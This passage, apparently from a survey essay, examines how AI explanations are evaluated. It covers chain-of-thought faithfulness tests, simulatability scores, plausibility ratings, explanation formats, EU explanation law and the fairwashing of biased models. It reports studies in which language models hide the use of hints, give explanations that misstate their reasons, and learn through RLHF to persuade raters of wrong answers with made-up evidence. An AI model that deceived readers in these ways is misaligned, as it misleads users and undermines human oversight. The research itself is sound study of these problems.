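| Seed-1.6-Flash | March 2026 | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | March 2026 | 89.9% |

The scores in this table depend heavily on who or what does the checking, so the apparent progress may not be real. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 changed answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance on hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with the user.

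Users would also see far fewer acknowledgements of the hint than these scores suggest. By keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this to mean that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but it may be missing only because answers are short and leave out most of the trace. Either way, a model can pass the test because its trace mentions the hint, even if a user who reads only the answer never learns about it.

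A trace can also pass and mislead the people who do read it. Suppose a hint that an expert favours B leads the model to answer B, but the trace calls the hint irrelevant and gives other reasons for the answer. A keyword count would record an acknowledgement, but readers would conclude that the hint made no difference. A careful judge could catch this, but no judge could catch an omission that the test doesn't cover. If a bank's chatbot always mentioned planted remarks but never mentioned postcodes, it would get a perfect score, and our loan applicant would still not know why the bank refused her.

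*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the opposite criticism, that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. This seems right if "faithful" means that the model relied on the steps in the trace, since a hint could steer the model towards a line of argument that it then uses. Such a trace is incomplete, and whether it misleads depends on the reader's question. The omission matters little to someone checking the argument for B, but it hides the key fact from someone who wants to know whether outside opinions sway the model.

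The test may also be producing less data, because it only yields data when a hint changes the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this happens less and less as models improve. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

### Predicting answers to altered questions

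Mayne and colleagues propose a test that doesn't rely on tricking the model. If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They give a second model, the predictor, a question and the first model's answer, and ask it to predict the first model's answer to a slightly different question. The predictor tries this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

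NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If the predictor gets 70% right without the explanations and 79% with them, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so NSG is 30%.

The altered questions were real cases from existing datasets that differed from the original in at most two facts. This is a sensible choice because the explanation "Rejected if income is low" matched the postcode model on 96% of ordinary applicants but would do badly on pairs who differ only in income.

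Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about matters such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Explanations helped for every model, with NSG between 11% and 37%, and the conclusion was the same for reasoning traces. They also counted how often an explanation led all five of their predictors to the wrong answer, and called these cases highly misleading:

| Model (tests published February 2026) | Highly misleading explanations |
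|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8% |

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. A reader of either explanation would believe the victims' sex was irrelevant. Such cases weren't typical, though. In predictions of people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common when the altered fact was education or occupation, but not when it was race, sex or age.

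A positive score is weaker evidence of self-description than it looks. The researchers also replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. These substitutes can't report what happened inside the first model, yet they did nearly as well:

| Models explained | NSG, own explanations | NSG, another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
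| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasize that models' own explanations scored higher than an outsider's in every model family, and the gap is too consistent to be chance. But the outsider's guesses scored 88% to 95% as high. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving a sensible argument for the answer, which works because models tend to weigh the same facts in similar ways. A fabricated but typical explanation would score well. Mayne and colleagues also warn that NSG is an average, so it can't offer the assurance that safety-critical uses need.

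Their predictors were models, and people may not benefit as much. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with both models and people, using yes-or-no general knowledge questions. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker AI judge by about 30 percentage points and of a stronger one by about 15. When 28 human volunteers predicted the answers of GPT-4, an older model, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations, and their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

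The gain in accuracy was about 14 extra correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Participants saw the explanation only on their second attempt, so some of the added confidence may come from seeing the question twice. Still, confidence rose far more than accuracy did. Some participants dropped a correct prediction because of a detail in the explanation that did not affect the model's next answer. Hong and Roth call such explanations persuasive but not diagnostic.

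### Would human ratings do better?

If formal tests leave out the reader, an obvious proposal is to have readers score the explanations. Many researchers already do a version of this when they measure plausibility. They ask people how reasonable an explanation seems, or compute how closely it matches the features people would have marked as important. Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, cite a review of 181 papers that introduced an explanation method and tested it quantitatively. Plausibility was the most popular of twelve criteria, used in 68 of the papers.

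The case for plausibility is fairly strong at first sight. People find plausible explanations easier to understand and are more willing to trust the decisions they explain. We judge one another's explanations by how reasonable they sound, so it seems natural to judge a machine's the same way. Plausibility may also be a good sign about the model itself, since a model that relies on the same features as a human expert has probably learned something sound and may predict better.

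Jin and colleagues accept parts of this argument but don't think it justifies selecting explanations by plausibility. The comparison with people fails because models don't decide as people do. Suppose a method correctly reports that our applicant's postcode lowered her score by three points. A rater who expects banks to look at income will find this odd and prefer a method that wrongly names income. The first method then gets a lower rating for revealing what an auditor needs to know. Training a model to use sensible features may improve the model, but it doesn't make an explanation method better at reporting which features the model uses.

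They worry most about wrong decisions that come with plausible explanations. If every answer comes with an equally convincing explanation, a reader with nothing else to go on will accept wrong answers as often as right ones. A person and an AI working together then can't do better than whichever of them is better alone. People may also lose trust in the whole system once they find out how many of the convincing explanations supported mistakes.

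Jin and colleagues would still use plausibility as an intermediate step. They suggest optimizing explanations to be convincing when the model is right and unconvincing when it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system, which highlighted content words for right answers and punctuation marks for wrong ones, would score very well by this standard without explaining anything about the model. Such explanations are acceptable to a user who only wants to know whether to rely on an answer. For other purposes, an explanation must also be faithful, which Jin and colleagues assume from the start.

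An experiment with 205 people by Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, shows how far language models are from that ideal. Each participant saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten of the answers were right and thirty were wrong, and a language model had written the explanations for both in the same range of styles. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on. In about 65% of cases, they named the explanation.

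| What the participant relied on | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Their own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

People who relied on the explanation trusted right and wrong answers equally. Fan and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge protects people, but the table only partly supports this. People who relied on their own knowledge had more trust in right answers, but their trust in wrong answers was almost the same as that of people who relied on the explanation. Participants also weren't assigned to rely on one or the other, and they probably relied on their own knowledge for the questions they found easier.

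The researchers had removed the explanations that a language model rated least trustworthy, so the experiment doesn't measure how convincing an ordinary mistake is. But the proposal at issue is to select explanations by their ratings, and the explanations selected that way here didn't help readers tell right from wrong.

Feedback on whether answers are correct may help more than ratings. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models were very good at persuading people of false answers to science questions. When participants could find out the true answers, they came to rely more on an assistant that had been helpful than on one that had not. This only partly corrected their reliance, and most users don't have the true answers to check against.

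### Training on approval

Developers also train models on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a reward model to imitate those judgments, and then train the original model to get high scores from the reward model. Goodhart's law is likely to apply here, because approval is only a stand-in for what the developers want.

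Scoring by human approval is especially unreliable for explanations. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, note that a reward model receives the answer and the explanation but not how the language model reached the answer. It can therefore reward an explanation for sounding appropriate but cannot penalize one for being untrue. They found that training with such a reward model can make explanations less faithful. When they gave the reward model an estimate of which parts of the input had caused the answer, the trained model produced fewer misleading explanations, at least in their controlled settings.

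The best-known experiment on people is older. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, it wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to check it. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could count how often people accepted wrong ones:

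| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after the training, although the models had hardly become more accurate. On the stories, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer checking these programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Wen and colleagues attribute the result to Goodhart's law and stress that it came from standard training, with no attempt to produce deception.

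Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast serious doubt on the word "standard". They examined the code for the story task and found that it cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model never saw the story. The training therefore couldn't teach the model to be right, and the model could raise its score only by being persuasive.

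They then repeated the training with the chatbot ratings, using a newer language model and giving both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the reward did not rise at the expense of accuracy, unlike in their rerun of the original set-up, so some of the original effect may have depended on the older model.

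Wen and colleagues reply in a second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that shortened inputs are common in practice and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The second point has some force, since many real raters are in that position. However, Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentioned neither restriction.

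The critics didn't repeat the tests on people, and they reran only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the cuts affected only about a third of the problems. The original measurements of people therefore stand. They show that wrong answers from these trained models fooled readers more often, but they are poor evidence that ordinary training has this effect. Together, the two papers suggest that what approval rewards depends largely on whether its source can check the answer. If it can, being right is the easiest way to win approval. Otherwise, a model can win approval only by being persuasive.

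*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some independent support. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the highest satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In a marketplace scenario, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The study measured the wording of responses, so we can't infer from it how many readers would have believed them.

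### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues compared the different kinds of explanation by testing whether each helped people notice an AI's mistakes. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument about such a problem but could rarely solve one themselves.

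Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four varied. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and the third a summary of it. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was correct. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer.

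The paper reports recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted, and accuracy, the share of all answers that they judged correctly. Because half the answers were wrong, these two numbers determine how many wrong answers people accepted:

wrong answers accepted = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

For the group that saw only the answer, this is 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533. The table also gives false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

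| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Elsewhere the paper lists the wrong answers accepted directly, with figures that differ from these by about one point at most.

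Palod and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. Traces increased the acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by 2, which is informative by any ordinary standard, and they matched two-sided explanations in accuracy. The data also don't support the claim that traces and post-hoc explanations increased false trust compared with showing no explanation, since false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer.

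The one-sided explanation fits the description better because it increased people's acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points. But it increased their acceptance of right answers by 14 points, so it too left them somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

All that remains of the conclusion is that traces and two-sided explanations lead readers to make different kinds of mistakes. Out of 100 answers, half of them wrong, readers of traces would accept about 38 right and 28 wrong ones, while readers of two-sided explanations would accept about 34 right and 23 wrong ones. The second result is better if acting on a wrong answer does more harm than ignoring a right one, as it often does in medicine.

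The balance also depends on how accurate the AI is. Palod and colleagues set its accuracy at 50% because false trust is rare when nearly every answer is right. If people accepted answers at the same rates from an AI that was right 90% of the time, readers of traces would correctly judge 73% of its answers, while readers of two-sided explanations would correctly judge 66%.

These comparisons are all uncertain because each group made about 200 judgments. Two groups' accuracy would have to differ by around ten points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and none of the overall differences is that large. The advantage of two-sided explanations also varied with the type of problem. For problems that people thought they might solve with more time, accuracy was 64% with two-sided explanations and 47% with the answer alone. For problems they had no idea how to solve, traces did slightly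 better than two-sided explanations on both accuracy and false trust.

A two-sided explanation is also no more faithful than a one-sided one. A different model wrote both after R1 had answered, so the arguments in them may have played no part in R1's calculation. If a two-sided explanation helps, it does so by giving readers a reason to reject the answer. This helps them check the answer but doesn't show them how the AI produced it.

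The participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. They therefore found the text that R1 generated on the way to its answer less helpful than an argument that another model wrote afterwards. A developer who chose the format with the highest rating would have picked the one-sided explanations, with which people accepted the most wrong answers.

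## What formal criteria contribute to transparency in practice and in law

Rejected applicants, auditors and engineers may all ask a bank to be transparent about its model, but for different purposes. An explanation makes a model transparent to someone if it gives them the true beliefs they need for their purpose, which a high score or rating does not guarantee.

Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explanations, from getting people to accept a system to finding errors in its reasoning. They also distinguish "Why did the system deny me credit?" from "Why am I not creditworthy?" A faithful explanation answers only the first question, and the system may have denied someone credit for reasons that have little to do with whether they would repay.

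### What each reader needs

| Reader's purpose | Criterion that helps | False belief that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant wants to get the loan next time | The counterfactual is valid | This change is her only option |
| An applicant wants to contest the refusal | The stated facts are a sufficient reason | No other fact could have led to a refusal |
| An auditor looks for discrimination | Changing only a protected fact, such as sex, never changes the output | The model doesn't disadvantage women |
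| A developer looks for faults | Changing an internal part has the predicted effect | The part does the same thing in untested cases |

Suppose our first applicant has moved out of the listed postcode, but the bank still has her old address. The counterfactual with an income of 4,500 is valid for the data on file, but it gives her no reason to check her address. The sufficient reason would give her one, because it includes her postcode as well as her income. When a decision has several sufficient reasons, though, the bank could give her one that doesn't involve the mistake.

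An auditor can take real applications, change only the applicant's sex and run the model again. If no decision changes, the model doesn't use sex directly in those cases. It may still penalize part-time work and refuse far more women as a result. The auditor has to compare refusal rates for men and women to notice this, which requires no explanation of the model. But the rates don't show what caused the difference, so the auditor needs both kinds of test.

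Developers are in the best position to use formal criteria. If a test suggests that one unit produces the postcode penalty, an engineer can switch it off and see whether the penalty disappears. If the engineer is wrong about the unit, the failed repair will probably reveal the mistake. Developers also gain nothing by fooling themselves, although the practitioners whom Kaur and colleagues observed still overlooked most of the planted faults. Applicants can't run the model, and the bank explaining their refusal may not want them to contest it.

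### The refused phone contract

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in February 2025 what this phrase requires. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy.

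The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrets excused it from telling CK more than it already had. It had given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court held that this information did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The agency still told her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, considered its duty to explain fulfilled.

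CK then went to court herself to have the ruling enforced. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's information was false. The agency had disclosed a score that indicated very good credit, but in its actual profiling it had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

A court-appointed expert listed what CK should receive: the data about her that the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. So that she could check this, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court worried that any company could give people false information if they had no way to check it.

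The CJEU held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, even when the calculation is complex. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The main purpose of the right is to let people contest a decision, which they can't do effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it.

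A complete formula would be perfectly faithful to the model, so the court evidently requires more than faithfulness. An explanation must describe what was "actually applied", which concerns its relation to the model, and it must also be "intelligible" to the reader. Most formal criteria in the research literature cover only the relation to the model.

The court also suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell someone to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This comes close to asking for counterfactuals. If the agency's real profile of CK differed from the score it had disclosed to her, the agency must explain the difference.

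A company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the competent authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. EU law therefore overrides the Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An independent body can compare the explanation with the protected material, even though CK does not automatically get everything on the expert's list. This only helps if CK knows to complain and the authority has the expertise to make the comparison.

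### What the AI Act adds and when

The EU's AI Act contains two further rules on explanations of high-risk systems, which include many used for credit, hiring and education. Article 13 protects deployers, the Act's term for the companies and agencies that use such a system. According to RGPD's *Article 13*, providers must design these systems so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and must supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear.

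The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changed some of the dates in July 2026:

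| Rule | Who can use it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | People subject to fully automated decisions | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, with doubts |

Article 86 should apply from the general date, 2 August 2026, though this has to be inferred. The amendment postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Article 13, but not Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The list of dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* also contains no exception for Article 86.

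But Article 86 may protect hardly anyone yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. The amended Act also exempts systems already in use before the high-risk rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) likewise reads the exemption as covering the operators of these older systems. If a court read the exemption literally, a bank could keep using its present model for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities would have until August 2030 to comply.

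A court might read the exemption more narrowly. The amendment's preamble discusses it mainly in terms of companies that want to keep selling the same system without new certification, and a bank can explain a refusal without redesigning its model. But the exemption itself covers the whole Act and makes no exception for Article 86.

Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, therefore considers Article 86 relevant only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. If the bank's computer refuses our applicant without human involvement, she can already use the GDPR. Article 86 matters more if a loan officer makes the decision based on the model's output.

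### Complying without informing anyone

None of these rules mentions a faithfulness score. They all depend on what a person can understand or do, so a bank could not comply just by reporting 96% fidelity for its explanations. Scores could still become important through technical standards. Under the AI Act, systems that meet official standards are presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover. The late arrival of the standards was one of the main reasons for the postponement. If a standard measured interpretability by a deletion score, a provider could gain a legal advantage by optimizing the score, even if deployers understood the system no better. It is too early to say whether any standard will do this.

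For now, the vague wording of Article 86 leaves companies a good deal of discretion over how to comply. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses from the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs, notes that the article has no detailed instructions. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. This seems the right aim, but someone still has to judge whether a given letter to a customer achieves it.

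Suppose our bank writes that it used the applicant's income, debts, years in her job and postcode, and that an income of 4,500 would have been enough. The letter is short and true, lists the data used and states a change that would have led to a different result, so it arguably meets the standard in the CJEU's judgment. But the applicant doesn't know that a different postcode alone could have reversed the decision. A court that took the purpose of the right seriously might reject the letter, because she needs this fact to contest the refusal. But she would have to suspect that something was missing before she took the letter to court.

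Article 86 leaves a similar gap, because somebody has to decide what the "main elements" of a decision are. A bank could pick them by feature attribution, but the result depends on whom the bank compares the applicant with. Earlier we compared her with the average applicant. Suppose the bank instead uses the average successful applicant from the listed postcodes, who earns 5,000, pays 500 on debts and has held the same job for over five years. This person scores 10 − 1 + 1 − 3 = 7 points.

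| Feature | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with successful applicants from listed postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −2 | −4 |
| Debts | 0 | 0 |
| Years in the job | −1 | −1 |
| Postcode | −3 | 0 |
| Total difference | −6 | −5 |

Both columns satisfy Shapley's axioms and add up correctly. The bank could even defend the second as fairer, because it compares her with people from similar areas. Yet the most important element in the first column is missing from the second, and a reader who sees only the second will probably conclude that the bank ignored her postcode.

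### How to make an unfair model look fair

A bank that uses postcodes unlawfully has an obvious reason to prefer the second column. Such a choice can take little effort. Martens and colleagues give the example of a lender that hides the role of gender, which it could do by having a program discard every explanation that mentions it. They also imagine a carmaker that attributes an accident to poor road conditions and leaves out its car's delayed braking. The road conditions may well have contributed, so nobody could call the explanation false.

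Secrecy alone doesn't prove bad intent, because honest and dishonest companies have some of the same reasons for saying little. Martens and colleagues note that explanations can expose personal data or a company's trade secrets, and that fraudsters can use explanations to avoid detection.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) studied a more systematic kind of concealment in *Fairwashing*. Using real data about incomes and reoffending, they generated many simple sets of rules that imitate an unfair model and found some that matched it closely but appeared fairer.

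A simple calculation shows why fidelity gives so little protection. Suppose a model approves 70% of applicants from the majority and 40% of those from a minority. A stand-in rule copies it exactly for the majority but also approves thirty minority applicants whom the model refuses:

| Group | Model approves | Rule approves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (900 people) | 630 | 630 | 100% |
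| Minority (100 people) | 40 | 70 | 70% |
| Everyone | 670 | 700 | 97% |

A 30-point gap has disappeared at the cost of three points of fidelity. The smaller the minority, the cheaper this becomes.

The obvious defence is to report fidelity separately for each group. Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022) developed this idea in *Washing the Unwashable* and found that fidelity differs much more between groups when someone has deliberately chosen the rules to look fair than when the rules are honest. A bank that knew about this check could make its rule equally wrong for both groups. To hide the whole gap, the rule would then have to approve 15 percentage points fewer of the majority and 15 more of the minority. This would reduce fidelity to 85%, which in this example is five times the loss needed to hide the gap without the check. The auditor also has to know which group each applicant belongs to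 and think of checking that group.

Attributions can also fail because LIME and SHAP test the model on altered copies of a case, many of which look unlike any real person. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that detect such copies. These models use a sensitive fact such as race to decide about real people but something harmless for the altered copies, so the attribution often puts the harmless feature at the top. Hsia and colleagues later used the same trick in their wrapper to raise deletion scores.

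One defence is to make the altered copies more realistic, so that the model can't distinguish them from real cases. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) report in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* that this made LIME and SHAP harder to fool. The title refers to cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An auditor can also inspect the code, or change just one fact about a real applicant, which leaves less for the model to detect.

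Neither defence helps if the explanation is faithful but the company chose the model to get that explanation. In *X-hacking* (2024), Sharma, Redyuk and colleagues used automated machine learning to search many models of similar accuracy for one with the desired explanation. For features open to this manipulation, a search guided by earlier results was on average about three times as fast as random sampling. The danger was greatest when several features in the data carried the same information.

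Income and postcode were such features for the bank that refused everyone in certain postcodes. If the bank switched to the income rule, a faithful attribution would give postcode exactly zero, but the bank would still refuse 95% of applicants from those postcodes and about 3% of the others. The attribution would be true, and an applicant who raised her income would get a loan. The attribution would mislead only an auditor who took it as evidence that applicants from all neighbourhoods now had similar chances.

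No test of the chosen model can reveal how many others the company tried. An auditor could ask for a record of the search, or train other models of similar accuracy and see how much their explanations vary. The record is useful only if it is complete, and training other models requires the company's data. Comparing refusal rates is a much simpler way to detect the effect on neighbourhoods.

### When interests conflict

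Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that better methods cannot solve this problem. Most people who have a legal right to an explanation want it from a company whose interests oppose theirs. The company chooses the explanation method, its settings and the data for comparison, and no one can prove the choice wrong because there is no agreed true explanation to check it against. Explanations computed after the decision are therefore unsuitable for achieving the law's aims. Bordt and colleagues think lawmakers should discuss more openly what they want explanations for, since other measures may often work better.

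The comparison groups in our table support the central step of this argument. Both attributions were correct, and the axioms gave no basis for choosing between them. Asking the bank for a statement of scope, which helped readers in Xuan and colleagues' experiment, would also be of little use if the bank decided what to put in it.

But the argument applies only when interests conflict. A developer looking for a fault has no reason to choose a flattering explanation. Even a bank and its customer sometimes want the same thing, for example when the bank would gladly lend to her next year and wants her to know how to qualify.

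Another reply is that an explanation commits the company to a claim. If our bank writes that an income of 4,500 would have been enough, and then refuses someone with that income whose other facts are identical, the two letters are evidence against the bank. CK's case turned partly on such a contradiction, between a good score and a refusal. A consumer organisation that collected hundreds of letters might find more contradictions. Comparing letters can expose false explanations but not selective ones, because true statements about income never contradict each other, even if every letter leaves out the postcode.

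Regulators could remove a company's choice of explanation by fixing the comparison group for attributions, or by requiring the company to list every change to a single input that would have reversed the decision. For our applicant, the list would contain only income and postcode. Setting such a rule in advance is much better than looking for cherry-picking afterwards, since Hinns and colleagues found that even an auditor with full access may not be able to detect it. Requiring a list would work less well for complicated models, where it might contain hundreds of changes, or none if only combinations of changes reversed the decision.

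The remaining option is to let somebody independent run the model. An auditor with this access mostly doesn't need the company's explanations, because she can change the postcode herself and see how the output changes. Data protection authorities can already demand all the information they need for their tasks. The AI Act now also provides for fines on companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to requests from the AI Office, the EU body that supervises certain AI systems. Many national authorities are less well prepared. In mid-2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, several member states had not yet appointed theirs.

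Bordt and colleagues are right about explanations that the company selects and nobody else can check. But their conclusion is too pessimistic for a system like the one the CJEU describes, in which the explanation helps the applicant decide whether to complain and an authority can then check the explanation. Martens and colleagues support proposals that would go further by requiring developers of explanation systems to disclose the risks to regulators in advance. They observe that the people who receive explanations currently have to assess the quality themselves.

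### Checking the criteria against people

To prescribe a criterion, regulators would need to know whether it works for the people who will read the explanations. The most direct way to find out is to give those readers explanations with different scores for a model whose behaviour the researchers know, then ask them how the model behaves. For applicants, the researchers could count false beliefs about what would change the decision. For auditors, they could plant discrimination in some of the models and count how often the auditors find it. They would also need a comparison group without explanations.

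Such studies are expensive because they need many participants. Suppose an explanation that scores well reduces the share of applicants with a certain false belief from 40% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers need about 350 people in each group. Researchers can also find only the false beliefs they think to ask about. And if they test only explanations produced in good faith, they learn little about those a company might select from thousands of candidates. The law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study would probably have judged the bail model more accurately if nobody had chosen the explanations to mislead them.

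A criterion can also become less informative over time. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) reports early evidence of this in question-answering systems that select sentences from a text to support their answers. The usual scores measured how well these sentences matched the ones human annotators had marked. When people rated the quality of the explanations, their ratings correlated poorly with the scores. The scores also became less informative the more researchers used them, which Schuff and colleagues attributed to Goodhart's law.

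They may be right, but a correlation can also weaken without anyone exploiting the score. In the earlier model of regressional Goodhart, where M = G + noise and both parts have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between score and quality is

1 / √(1 + 1) ≈ 0.71

If researchers abandon the worst systems and the remaining ones differ only half as much in quality, the correlation falls to

0.5 / √(0.25 + 1) ≈ 0.45

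The score measures quality as accurately as before, but the systems have become harder to tell apart. Researchers could distinguish this from real gaming by including some old, weak systems in each new test. If the score still separated these from the new ones as clearly as people did, gaming would be a less likely explanation. The ratings also measured only plausibility, as in Liedeker and colleagues' study.

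### A card for each metric

Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that everyone who introduces a metric for explanations should fill in an evaluation card that records the metric's known weaknesses. They reviewed eleven surveys of the field and found that different papers use the same name for different metrics, and often don't state which property a metric is supposed to measure.

The card has entries for the property the metric is meant to measure, the assumptions behind the metric and the evidence that it works. It also records whether the metric involves human participants, which should discourage people from drawing conclusions about users from a purely technical score. The most unusual entry is "gaming risk", where the metric's inventor has to describe how a method could get a high score without improving the property.

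Gipiškis and Kurasova filled in a card for Deletion AUC, which removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, step by step, and tracks the model's confidence. These are some of the entries, in shortened form:

| Entry | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|
| Property | Faithfulness |
| Tested on people? | No |
| Main assumption | Replacing features, for example with black or blurred pixels, doesn't itself break the model |
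| Gaming risk | A method selects features whose removal makes the input look unnatural, so confidence falls for the wrong reason |
| Known failure | If several features carry the same information, a good explanation can score badly |
| Advice | Don't use this metric alone |

A regulator who read this card would know not to base a standard on this metric alone. That is useful, and the card takes very little effort to fill in. But the gaming-risk entry covers only an explanation method that picks convenient features, and leaves out the possibility that someone could keep the explanations the same and change the model, as Hsia and colleagues did with their wrapper. The template encourages this omission because its question is about how a *method* could get a high score.

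The card also has no entry for the formula or for whether higher values are better. In the original definition, Deletion AUC is the area under the confidence curve. A good explanation makes confidence fall quickly, so the area should be small, but the example card treats a high score as good. A reader who combined the card with results from the original software could rank the methods in exactly the wrong order.

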